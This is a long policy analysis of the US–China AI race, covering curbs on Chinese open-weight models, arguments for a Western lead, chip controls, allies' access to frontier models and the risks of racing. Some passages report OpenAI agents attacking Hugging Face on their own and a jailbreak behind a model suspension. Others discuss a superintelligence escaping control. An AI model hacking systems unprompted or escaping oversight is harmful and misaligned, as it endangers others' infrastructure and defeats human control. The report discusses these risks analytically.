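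Washington has considered several measures that stop short of a ban. In July, The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* described plans to put Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issue security warnings, and make American companies that host Chinese models liable for them. By November, officials were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that the government had sanctioned no Chinese developer over distillation, though it had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for other reasons.

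Supporters of restrictions argue that the models' safeguards are weak and that cheap Chinese models are driving American developers of open models out of the market. In one set of CAISI tests, according to CNAS (2026), a DeepSeek model never refused to help with hacking or online fraud, including romance scams, while similar American models refused almost every request. Restrictions would also reduce the number of American companies running agents that outsiders can easily hijack, and make it harder for China to use those companies' dependence on Chinese models as leverage.

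But a ban would do little to stop misuse. A fraudster can download the model from a server abroad or use a copy made before the ban, and is unlikely to obey the law anyway. Companies that obeyed would lose a cheap tool that is also useful for defence. In July 2026 OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face on their own, and the company used open-weight models to defend itself, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A ban would also hinder safety research that requires access to a model's weights.

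A ban would also protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from cheaper competitors, so their warnings about Chinese models deserve some scepticism. Dean Ball of OpenAI predicted that the government would rely on vague warnings instead of a ban: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." He added that officials should not scare the big cloud companies away from hosting Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to less trustworthy providers. This is a good argument against harsh rules for hosts, even though OpenAI would gain from milder ones.

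More limited rules would deal with most of the risks to users. The government could keep sensitive data off services run by Chinese companies, and require any model, wherever it was made, to be tested for hijacking and insecure code before it is used in important systems. Remler wants CAISI to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. CAISI took about three weeks for GLM-5.2 and one week for Kimi K3, so this is ambitious but not absurd. The disclosure rule under discussion would be less useful unless it also made companies say where the model runs, because customers who know that a company uses Qwen still don't know whether their data goes to China.

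## Why do many in the West argue for staying ahead?

The case for staying ahead of China comes in several versions. The most complete one has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will shift power between states.
2. A lead in AI models turns into military and economic power, and into influence over the rules other countries follow.
3. The world would be worse off if the CCP led than if democracies did.
4. Western policy can preserve the present lead or widen it.
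5. A wide lead gives the leader room to be careful.

If all five claims are true, Western governments have good reason to stay as far ahead as they can. Most of the claims are predictions, which evidence can support or undermine. The claim that a CCP lead would be worse is partly a prediction about how each side would use its power and partly a value judgement, because it also depends on how much someone cares about free speech, elections and independent courts.

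### Who makes the case

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. This argument is mainly about size. An ecosystem in this sense includes chips, data centres and applications as well as models, so a country could have the largest one without having the best model.

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He accepted that some guardrails were needed but named none, and blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen". He also suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

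Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, makes the most extreme claim about power. If China pulled away on AI, he said, "then nothing else would matter", and America's large defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests he was partly answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

Anthropic relies more on the argument about caution. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House committee that winning was "necessary but not sufficient", because America also had to get safety right. He argued that AI reflects the society that builds it, and that America can manage the risk of accidents at home but not in China.

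*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, as saying that a country that falls behind may find it "impossible" ever to catch up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. In a Washington Post article that Al Jazeera summarised, the strategist Hal Brands calls the American lead real but not guaranteed, and warns that the data centres and chip factories behind it are becoming military targets.

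Many of these people would benefit if the public accepted their argument. Anduril sells weapons, Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and Trump and Bessent are defending an unpopular building boom in an election year. Newsmax's *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) adds that chip controls may help Anthropic by removing foreign buyers who would bid up chip prices. That is plausible, but a company can also profit from a correct warning.

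### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic set out the case most fully in its May 2026 paper on 2028, by when it expects AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of power. The paper describes a continuing contest with no finish line, on four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how widely its own economy uses them, how much of the world relies on them, and whether the country stays politically stable through the upheaval. Anthropic thinks capability matters most, because it drives much of the rest.

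In the good scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the models American laboratories release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. Foreign talent and allies are drawn to the United States, and Washington can use its lead to bargain with Beijing over AI safety and trade.

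In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster than America does. Because Chinese companies can use American chips at home, Huawei and Alibaba can export older Chinese ones to data centres in poorer countries, where they run cheap models that are good enough for most customers. Chinese military hackers get further into American infrastructure.

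In the paper's bad scenario, China is still a few months behind America, which is close to today's gap. Anthropic's introduction to the paper warns of China "even overtaking America", but the scenario mostly describes what would happen if the present gap persisted while the models became far more powerful.

The paper also combines outcomes that could happen separately. The United States could have a two-year lead in models and still lose foreign customers to cheaper Chinese ones, or have a serious accident of its own. If readers prefer the first of the paper's two futures when given only those two to compare, that doesn't show that a long lead would bring the other benefits described in it.

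### The policies, and what each one needs

Supporters draw five main policies from the case, and each relies on a different part of it.

| Policy | Main premise | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Policy can widen the lead | China can't replace American chips soon |
| Action against distillation | Policy can widen the lead | American companies can detect and block the copying |
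| Faster building of data centres and power plants | A lead turns into power | Compute or electricity is what limits American progress |
| Light regulation | Policy can preserve the lead | Safety rules would slow American developers significantly |
| Exports of American AI | A lead turns into influence over rules | Customers who buy American AI will also accept American standards |

Some of the proposals are specific. The White House wants to explore using location checks on advanced chips to detect smuggling. It also wants to control the component systems inside chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that America would need 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. The Commerce Department is to help companies sell chips, models and applications abroad as a package. Bessent told Congress that America needs more open models of its own to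 compete with Chinese ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

Light regulation fits badly with the rest of the case, because if the purpose of a lead is to leave room for caution, some of that room should go to safety rules. The White House wants to limit federal AI funding for states whose AI laws it considers burdensome. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, from American Global Strategies, an advisory firm that draws on former senior security officials, proposes a five-to-ten-year pause on conflicting state rules. It describes Chinese industries as "very lightly regulated", although China already has more rules for AI services than the United States does.

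### Should America sell China chips?

Supporters of staying ahead disagree most sharply about selling chips to China. Chhabra told the Senate that relaxing the controls could look as foolish in hindsight as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He fears a repeat of 5G mobile networks, where he says foreign suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until Chinese companies could undercut them. Amodei has compared recent chip sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Newsmax rightly replies that chips are not bombs, but this doesn't answer the objection that Chinese laboratories would use the chips to build better models.

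American Global Strategies thinks that controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful. It starts from the same sentence about the largest ecosystem that the White House uses, and argues that whoever has that ecosystem will need a significant presence in the Chinese market. A ban on sales there could therefore cause America to lose the race it is trying to win.

The two camps have different contests in mind. Selling China the advanced chips it lacks is a mistake if having the best model matters most, but it may be the right choice if market share matters more. Beijing's resistance to the H200 has weakened the case for sales, since America gains no market share from chips that China won't buy.

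### Will AI shift power between states?

A modest form of this premise is well supported. The American intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment treats AI as a central driver of power, and the armed forces of several countries already use it. In software security, for example, the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many flaws in one month with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview as in an average month of 2025. A state that had such a model first would gain an advantage in both cyber defence and cyber attack.

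Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter is much stronger, and nobody has evidence for it yet. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold brings a decisive or permanent advantage. That fairly describes the past few years, but a sudden jump could still happen once AI does most AI research.

Power could also move from governments to companies. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the leading laboratories could set technical and safety standards before governments do, and could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute. The American government has struggled with this too, and in early 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly close to cutting ties with Anthropic after months of argument over how the military could use Claude. An American lead in AI may therefore give Washington less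 power than it appears to.

### Lead in what, and by how much?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's argument vague. Amodei warns that if China led in AI, it would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would produce that result, since someone would still have to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the drones to the battlefield. He also asks exactly what China could do that America couldn't counter, whether it would work outside a benchmark, and whether the advantage would last beyond the next model release.

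Supporters' strongest argument for staying ahead concerns hacking. It is a specific ability that AI models can already use against real software, and an attacker needs only a few months' advantage to exploit flaws that nobody has repaired. But the advantage shrinks as defenders repair those flaws, and a country that is behind can repair some of them with its own models.

For other military uses, slow deployment can cancel a lead in models. Anthropic writes that a regime could field a new capability "in weeks, not years", while The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says armed forces take years to absorb AI. Both can be right, because armed forces can give analysts new software much faster than they can add new drones to a fleet.

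The link to economic power is weaker still. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that building the best models guarantees the United States and China the largest gains from AI, and the White House itself says that it is "the uses of technology that create economic growth". China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks, despite trailing in frontier models. The tracker measures influential research papers, not products, but it suggests that leading in one technology doesn't automatically bring leadership in others.

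The country with the best model does not automatically set the rules. Data cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) suggest that Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks on one measurement platform at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. A government choosing a system for its schools or tax office may care more about price than about whether the system can handle the hardest quarter of tasks. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and the US government has rushed to make a counter-offer.

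### Could a small lead become permanent?

Brose answers doubts like Bauschard's by arguing that AI research compounds. In the Cold War, he says, America could have answered a Soviet lead in missiles by building more of them, but with self-improving AI, the leader's models would keep pulling away. Amodei gives some support to the first part of this argument, that AI progress compounds. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by November experts were saying superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

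Some arithmetic shows what faster progress would do to a lead. Suppose again that the leader's effective compute, which counts better methods as well as chips, grows 13-fold a year, and that the follower takes the same path 6.5 months later. The follower then has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute. If progress became twice as fast and the delay stayed the same, it would have only a sixteenth:

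- at the present pace: 13^(6.5/12) ≈ 4
- at twice the pace: 13^(2 × 6.5/12) ≈ 16

The difference in ability would be much larger, but the follower would still reach every milestone 6.5 months after the leader, so compounding alone doesn't make a lead permanent. The leader would also have to slow the follower by keeping its methods secret, or use its few months to do something irreversible, such as crippling the follower's data centres.

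Brose's scenario also has China pulling ahead, even though American laboratories have far more compute. If China did take the lead through a breakthrough, America would be an unusually well-equipped follower. Vagle (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when America had more. Vagle thinks people who fear that China will win the AI race misjudge Beijing's capabilities in a similar way. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because people can test Chinese models, whereas the Americans of the 1950s had to guess at Soviet missile numbers.

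Other supporters appeal to deterrence. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to discourage aggression, and American Global Strategies says the lead is critical to deterring or winning a war. But deterrence requires only that an attacker expect to fail or suffer unacceptable losses. Bauschard accepts that goal, which requires good defences against Chinese drones and hackers but not necessarily a two-year lead.

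Nuclear weapons limit what either side could do with a lead. If James Fearon is right that a nuclear deterrent could survive even a superintelligent opponent, neither country could use a lead to conquer the other. A lead could still matter for spying, sabotage and conventional wars that neither side wants to turn nuclear. That is a serious advantage, but a much smaller one than Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" implies.

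### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Anthropic's main argument is about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance, arrests and detention, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could do much of this work instead. China's record in Xinjiang makes it reasonable to fear that the CCP would use AI this way.

But Xinjiang also shows that repression inside China doesn't depend on having the best models. The argument for staying ahead is stronger when it concerns people outside China, whom Beijing might pressure with better hacking tools.

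Clark also told Congress that AI from authoritarian countries would inevitably be "imbued with authoritarianism". When Anthropic asked DeepSeek's R1 models to act as content moderators, they gave harsher ratings to posts that criticised human-rights abuses, including those in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States. This suggests that censorship in training can affect a model's judgement well beyond Chinese politics. The test doesn't show that the effect is inevitable, and a developer could probably reduce it with further training.

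Some evidence supports the claim that American laboratories are more careful. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. But Amodei goes too far when he says that Chinese projects will run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". In the same essay, he describes an attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents and admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

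Bauschard accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the state. The charge is only partly fair, because Amodei says that China might lose control of its systems, and that there would be danger even if it kept control. But Bauschard is right to ask why Americans should expect to control systems powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

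Given this evidence, someone who values political freedom can reasonably prefer an American lead. That preference doesn't determine how large the lead should be, and it assumes that American institutions would restrain whoever controlled the technology.

### Can policy widen the lead?

The upper end of Anthropic's target, a lead of 12 to 24 months, is much harder to reach than the lower end. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 12-month lead requires 13 times the follower's effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires 13 × 13, or 169 times. The present 16-fold advantage in chips is enough for a 12-month lead if China can no longer learn from American models, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months for that case.

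A 24-month lead would need roughly another tenfold advantage from better methods, and American companies would have to keep those methods secret. Anthropic expects the advantage in chips to produce better methods, but it also expects progress to speed up, which would make that advantage worth fewer months. The lower end of the target is plausible for 2028, but the upper end depends on more secrecy than American laboratories have achieved so far.

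Washington also risks retaliation if it tightens its controls. China can restrict exports of the rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones, and American data centres rely on many Chinese components. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Trump and Amodei both want to stop China from catching up, but in September the administration was still holding back from its harshest options against smuggling and distillation. But in November it did act on remote access to chips. Amodei thinks a full set of controls, including better protection for model weights, could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

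### Does a lead leave room for caution?

Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks Beijing would take safety talks more seriously if America were far ahead. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so every extra month of lead is a month they could spend on safety.

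They might not use the lead that way. American models have led on Epoch AI's index since 2023, and for most of that time Washington treated regulation as a threat to that lead. In September, Trump cited the lead as a reason not to slow down, an argument politicians can make whether the lead is two months or two years. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails but also worried about losing America's lead.

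A lead over China doesn't remove the pressure from competitors at home, either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be trying to beat each other if every Chinese laboratory closed. A lead probably makes caution easier, but companies would still have to choose it. The best evidence that a lead helps is that the four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within hours of Amodei's essay, which they might not have done if a Chinese company had been in front. But carrying out a slowdown is much harder than endorsing one, and the companies would need government support for some of the coordination involved.

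Someone who accepts all five premises still has to decide how much danger to risk to stay ahead. Suppose a faster American programme cut the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 percentage points but raised the chance of a catastrophic accident by 2 points. This would be worthwhile only if the accident were less than five times as bad as the Chinese lead. Bessent, who thinks nothing else would matter if China pulled away, might well accept the trade. Someone who thinks an accident could kill everyone, but that people could eventually recover from a period of Chinese dominance, would refuse it.

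## What does national capability mean for US allies?

American companies own every frontier AI laboratory in the West, though supporters of staying ahead often speak of a lead for "democracies". If America stayed ahead, Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea would avoid depending on China, but they would have no control over the American models they used instead. For these countries, national capability has five parts, and a country can have some without the others.

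| Part | What it protects against | Where allies stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Own models | A foreign government or company withdrawing its model | None at the frontier |
| Own compute | Having nowhere to run models under national law | Some public supercomputers, mostly small by American standards |
| Assured access to foreign models | Sudden loss of the best models | No firm guarantee from Washington |
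| Power to evaluate and secure models | Using a model without knowing its dangers | Strong in Britain, weaker in the EU |
| Adoption | Missing the economic and military benefits | Possible with foreign models |

Strength in one part of national capability can make weakness in another more serious. For example, a country that adopts American models quickly but has no guarantee of access becomes more productive and also easier to pressure.

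### How allies lost access in 2026

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations in April. Canada, Japan and the EU were among the governments that asked for access so that they could prevent attacks, as Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) reported for Bloomberg. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AISI had already tested the model, but the German agency had not been able to.

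The Commerce Department's order of 12 June then barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it could not check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it believed officials were worried about a jailbreak. It called the flaws found using the jailbreak minor and said other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but the government had not given it a detailed explanation that it could dispute.

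Two weeks later, Washington let some "trusted" American companies use Mythos again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to an Axios report in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Fable became generally available again, while Mythos remained limited to vetted partners. In July, the European Commission was still negotiating access to Mythos, though it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

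Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that officials were focused on a domestic cybersecurity problem and hardly considered the allies, who were "mere collateral damage". If so, better relations with Washington would not have helped. But according to a Wired report discussed in Leicht's interview with 80,000 Hours, one reason for the order was that Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had ties to China. If the report is right, allies could reduce the risk of another cut-off by meeting American security standards.

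Britain has had better access than most, but not reliably. In September Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 but included similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This had not happened with an Anthropic model before, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. But OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so this was not a general American policy, though it might become one. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the US government had not published its new rules for frontier models, and that these rules might prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

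AISI cannot compel companies to give it access, so it depends on their consent. The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act to demand information and evaluate models, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, says that companies are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. In April AISI had more access than the EU did, probably because it had expertise the companies valued and could not fine them.

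### What Britain has bought so far

The British government launched its £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026 to invest in start-ups and give them computing time. Its first investment was in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, and six other companies received time on public supercomputers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Each start-up can receive up to 1 million chip-hours, roughly a third of what DeepSeek probably needed for R1's final training run and 0.3% of what xAI needed for Grok 4. That is enough for useful specialised work but not to train a frontier model from scratch.

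One company in the programme, Cosine, is nevertheless building what it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model, Lumen Sovereign. Banks, telecoms companies and arms makers have signed memoranda of understanding to help design it, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI model*. Such memoranda don't usually oblige signatories to buy the model. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes Lumen as a coding model targeted for delivery in late 2026.

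Most of the other British money is meant for later. June's £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan includes £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. The industry association techUK welcomed the package in *Budget Bytes* (2026) but called the sovereign AI money modest by global standards.

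### Europe's gigafactories

The EU is spending on computing sites. It already has 19 "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers, and one of its machines, JUPITER, is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys supercomputers. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum at 75,000 advanced chips for each of four medium sites and 100,000 for each of three large ones, or 600,000 if all seven are built.

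The headline investment is €30 billion, of which €10 billion would be public money. Very little of it is certain. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU contribution to each medium site as €100 million in a first phase and €400 million in a second. A large site can get twice as much. The totals for all seven are:

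- first phase: 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion
- second phase: 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion

If national governments match the EU's €5 billion, the public share reaches €10 billion. But only €1 billion of the EU money is firm, and the other €4 billion depends on an EU budget that the member states have not yet agreed. Most of the public money will come as a promise to buy computing time, so the gigafactories' builders have to raise the capital themselves. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026).

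No gigafactory is under construction. Bids were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 because national governments needed more time to commit money. The deadline for large sites has moved twice, most recently to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) but hoped projects could start within a year. Operators have up to 18 months after signing a contract to open a site, so a contract signed in mid-2027 might produce a working gigafactory in late 2028.

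The gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute, but the chips would still come from America, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. European users would depend less on American cloud companies but just as much on American chip designers. The US government could block further chip sales, though disabling chips already in use would be harder.

### National programmes against one laboratory

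OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. Britain's £750 million supercomputer will cost about $1.03 billion (at $1.375 to the pound), which equals seven and a half days of OpenAI's spending. The table gives the same calculation for the other programmes, assuming $1.15 to the euro.

| Programme | Announced | Days of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget | Delivered by late 2026 |
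|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money for UK AISI | £120 million | 1.2 | New money; the institute already tests frontier models |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million | 5 | First investments and computing time |
| UK national supercomputer | £750 million | 7.5 | Due in 2030 |
| EU gigafactories, firm EU money plus national match | €2 billion | 17 | Bidding still open |
| EU gigafactories, full plan | €30 billion | 252 | Bidding still open |

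This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because a government that buys chips usually gets more computing for its money than a company that rents them. But even the full European plan, which would take several years and serve thousands of users, would cost less than OpenAI planned to spend in one year.

Evaluation looks much more affordable. AISI is one of the world's leading testers of frontier models, and its extra funding equals about 29 hours of OpenAI's compute spending. Other allies could copy this part of Britain's strategy without an enormous budget, as long as the companies let them test the models.

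### Building a frontier model together

Leicht estimates that a group of allies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model. That is $125 billion a year, two and a half times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. He thinks Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could afford it together, but doubts that any treasury would pay its share today. The project would have no obvious customers, and the United States could pressure the allies to stop.

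The attraction of building a frontier model is that every other strategy depends on someone else's behaviour. An ally without its own model has to hope that America will keep selling access, or that cheaper models will stay close behind. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, is more optimistic than Leicht about the cost. It argues that allies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling the compute they have or plan to have, but that keeping up would take significantly more investment. Delays to the gigafactories suggest that pooling would be hard, since national budget procedures held up that much smaller project before anyone had chosen the sites.

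Allies could pursue a cheaper goal, a model a few months behind the frontier. Leicht objects that building one independently would cost almost as much as leading, and that copying requires access to American models. The first objection is too strong, because Chinese laboratories have stayed about six or seven months behind with a sixteenth of the compute, and copying probably explains only part of that. But Leicht is right that a model behind the frontier doesn't help if the danger is what America could do with a lead of a few months.

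### Specialising in something others need

The Netherlands has no frontier laboratory, but nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. Britain hopes to find a similar position in chip design, where it has Arm and a group of newer companies. The government says that 5% of a trillion-dollar market would bring in $50 billion, though it is hoping for that share rather than forecasting it.

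Leicht also suggests looking further down the supply chain. If AI designs a new drug, someone still has to test and manufacture it, and European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this work. A country that supplies something essential is harder to cut off. But the dependence is mutual, as Washington's limits on ASML's sales to China show.

### Buying American access

Leicht prefers a "compute-for-access" deal for most allies. American laboratories need more data centres, and an ally that could provide a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years might get a promise that its companies will have the same models as American ones. He would have the ally make the deal with the laboratory rather than the US government, because Washington tends to bring in unrelated disputes. The US technology agreement with Britain, for example, ran into trouble in December 2025 over food safety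 standards. A contract with an ally would also give the laboratory a reason to lobby against export limits that would force it to break that contract.

Leicht says the June order isn't evidence against such deals, since Americans lost access too and nobody received unequal treatment. But the order applied only to foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, and if it becomes able to, a similar order would cut off allies but not Americans. A contract with a laboratory can't override the US government, but it might still be worth having, since most disputes over access will probably be less serious than the one in June.

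Access also lets a country concentrate on adoption. *The Race Worth Winning*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper by Leicht and Dean Ball, who is now at OpenAI, calls adoption the race that middle powers can still win. British hospitals already use AI to help read about 210,000 chest X-rays a month. HM Treasury says the share of suspected lung cancers that doctors identify within 24 hours has risen as a result, and that the average wait for a follow-up scan has fallen from 6.3 to 5.6 days. These are the government's own figures, but they show why an ally may gain more from using AI well than from spending the same money on a model slightly behind the best.

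### Using open Chinese models

The June shutdown made open-weight models more attractive, because Washington can't switch off a downloaded copy. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable interruption to American access may push governments and companies towards Chinese models, which would weaken the influence Washington wants from its lead. But allies that rely on Chinese models accept political bias and weaker safeguards, and Beijing may restrict future releases.

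Allies can use more than one supplier. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes hedging among its four strategies, and Japan comes close to it, using Nvidia's chips and American cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models for government work. Hedging could also protect any country against another cut-off like June's. A government could use American models for everyday work and keep an open model from any country, tested by its own experts, ready to run on its own computers. Its services would then keep running through a cut-off, though on a model several months behind.

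## Could racing leave the West less safe?

Several scholars grant that a Chinese lead would be dangerous but think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous, even for the winner. In such a race, a country would try to build superintelligence before its rival and put speed ahead of precautions, which is narrower than competing with China over chips, exports or drones. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, stress that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without entering such a race.

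### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman say the case for America reaching superintelligence first depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power without suffering retaliation. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first, since otherwise China would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power would also follow.

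If Beijing understood that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to stop the project early. It could attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope that Washington would not answer a limited strike with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out:

- Beijing might not realise what was at stake, but then America would have nobody to race against.
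- Washington might hide the project, but its construction sites, electricity use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- Beijing might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America had no time to spare for safety.

Better security wouldn't help much either. If Chinese spies could steal the project's results, China would keep up, and if they couldn't, Beijing would have a stronger reason to attack.

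Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that losing control is both more likely and more dangerous if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. A system that could defeat any army could also destroy its builders if it escaped their control. A lead is most likely to become decisive if AI improves extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. But such fast improvement would leave developers little time to check whether the methods that controlled one system still worked on the next.

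Even a superintelligence that obeyed orders could end American democracy. Whoever gave the orders, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have as decisive an advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, and that a race would make the problem worse because the builders would work quickly, in secret and without public debate. But a superintelligence built slowly would also give its builders enormous power, so this is partly an argument against building one at all.

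The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works against people who believe AI would give a country a decisive advantage, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. It is much weaker against someone who wants a one-year lead because it would help with hacking and intelligence work. Beijing would hardly risk nuclear war over a lead that small, and AI would not have to improve explosively to produce it.

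Amodei's position is less clear. Anthropic's paper on 2028 describes a contest with no finish line, but in a 2024 essay he wanted democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's dominance after the Soviet collapse. A Chinese military planner who read that essay might well conclude that America wanted a decisive advantage.

### How a race could lead to war

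Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also name three risks of a race: America could lose, it could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of AI altogether. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would attack a rival's project. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not stop the project. It is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking another nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that saw its rival's AI improving itself might do the same. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were behind in an AI race regularly turned to direct military conflict, but this is weak evidence, since players of a game risk nothing.

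War could also start in a more ordinary way, such as through a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. AI is much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides might expect to win. One side might not know that hackers had already broken into its command systems. Military AI would also leave less time for decisions, and a country that feared a surprise attack might automate part of its nuclear response, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system.

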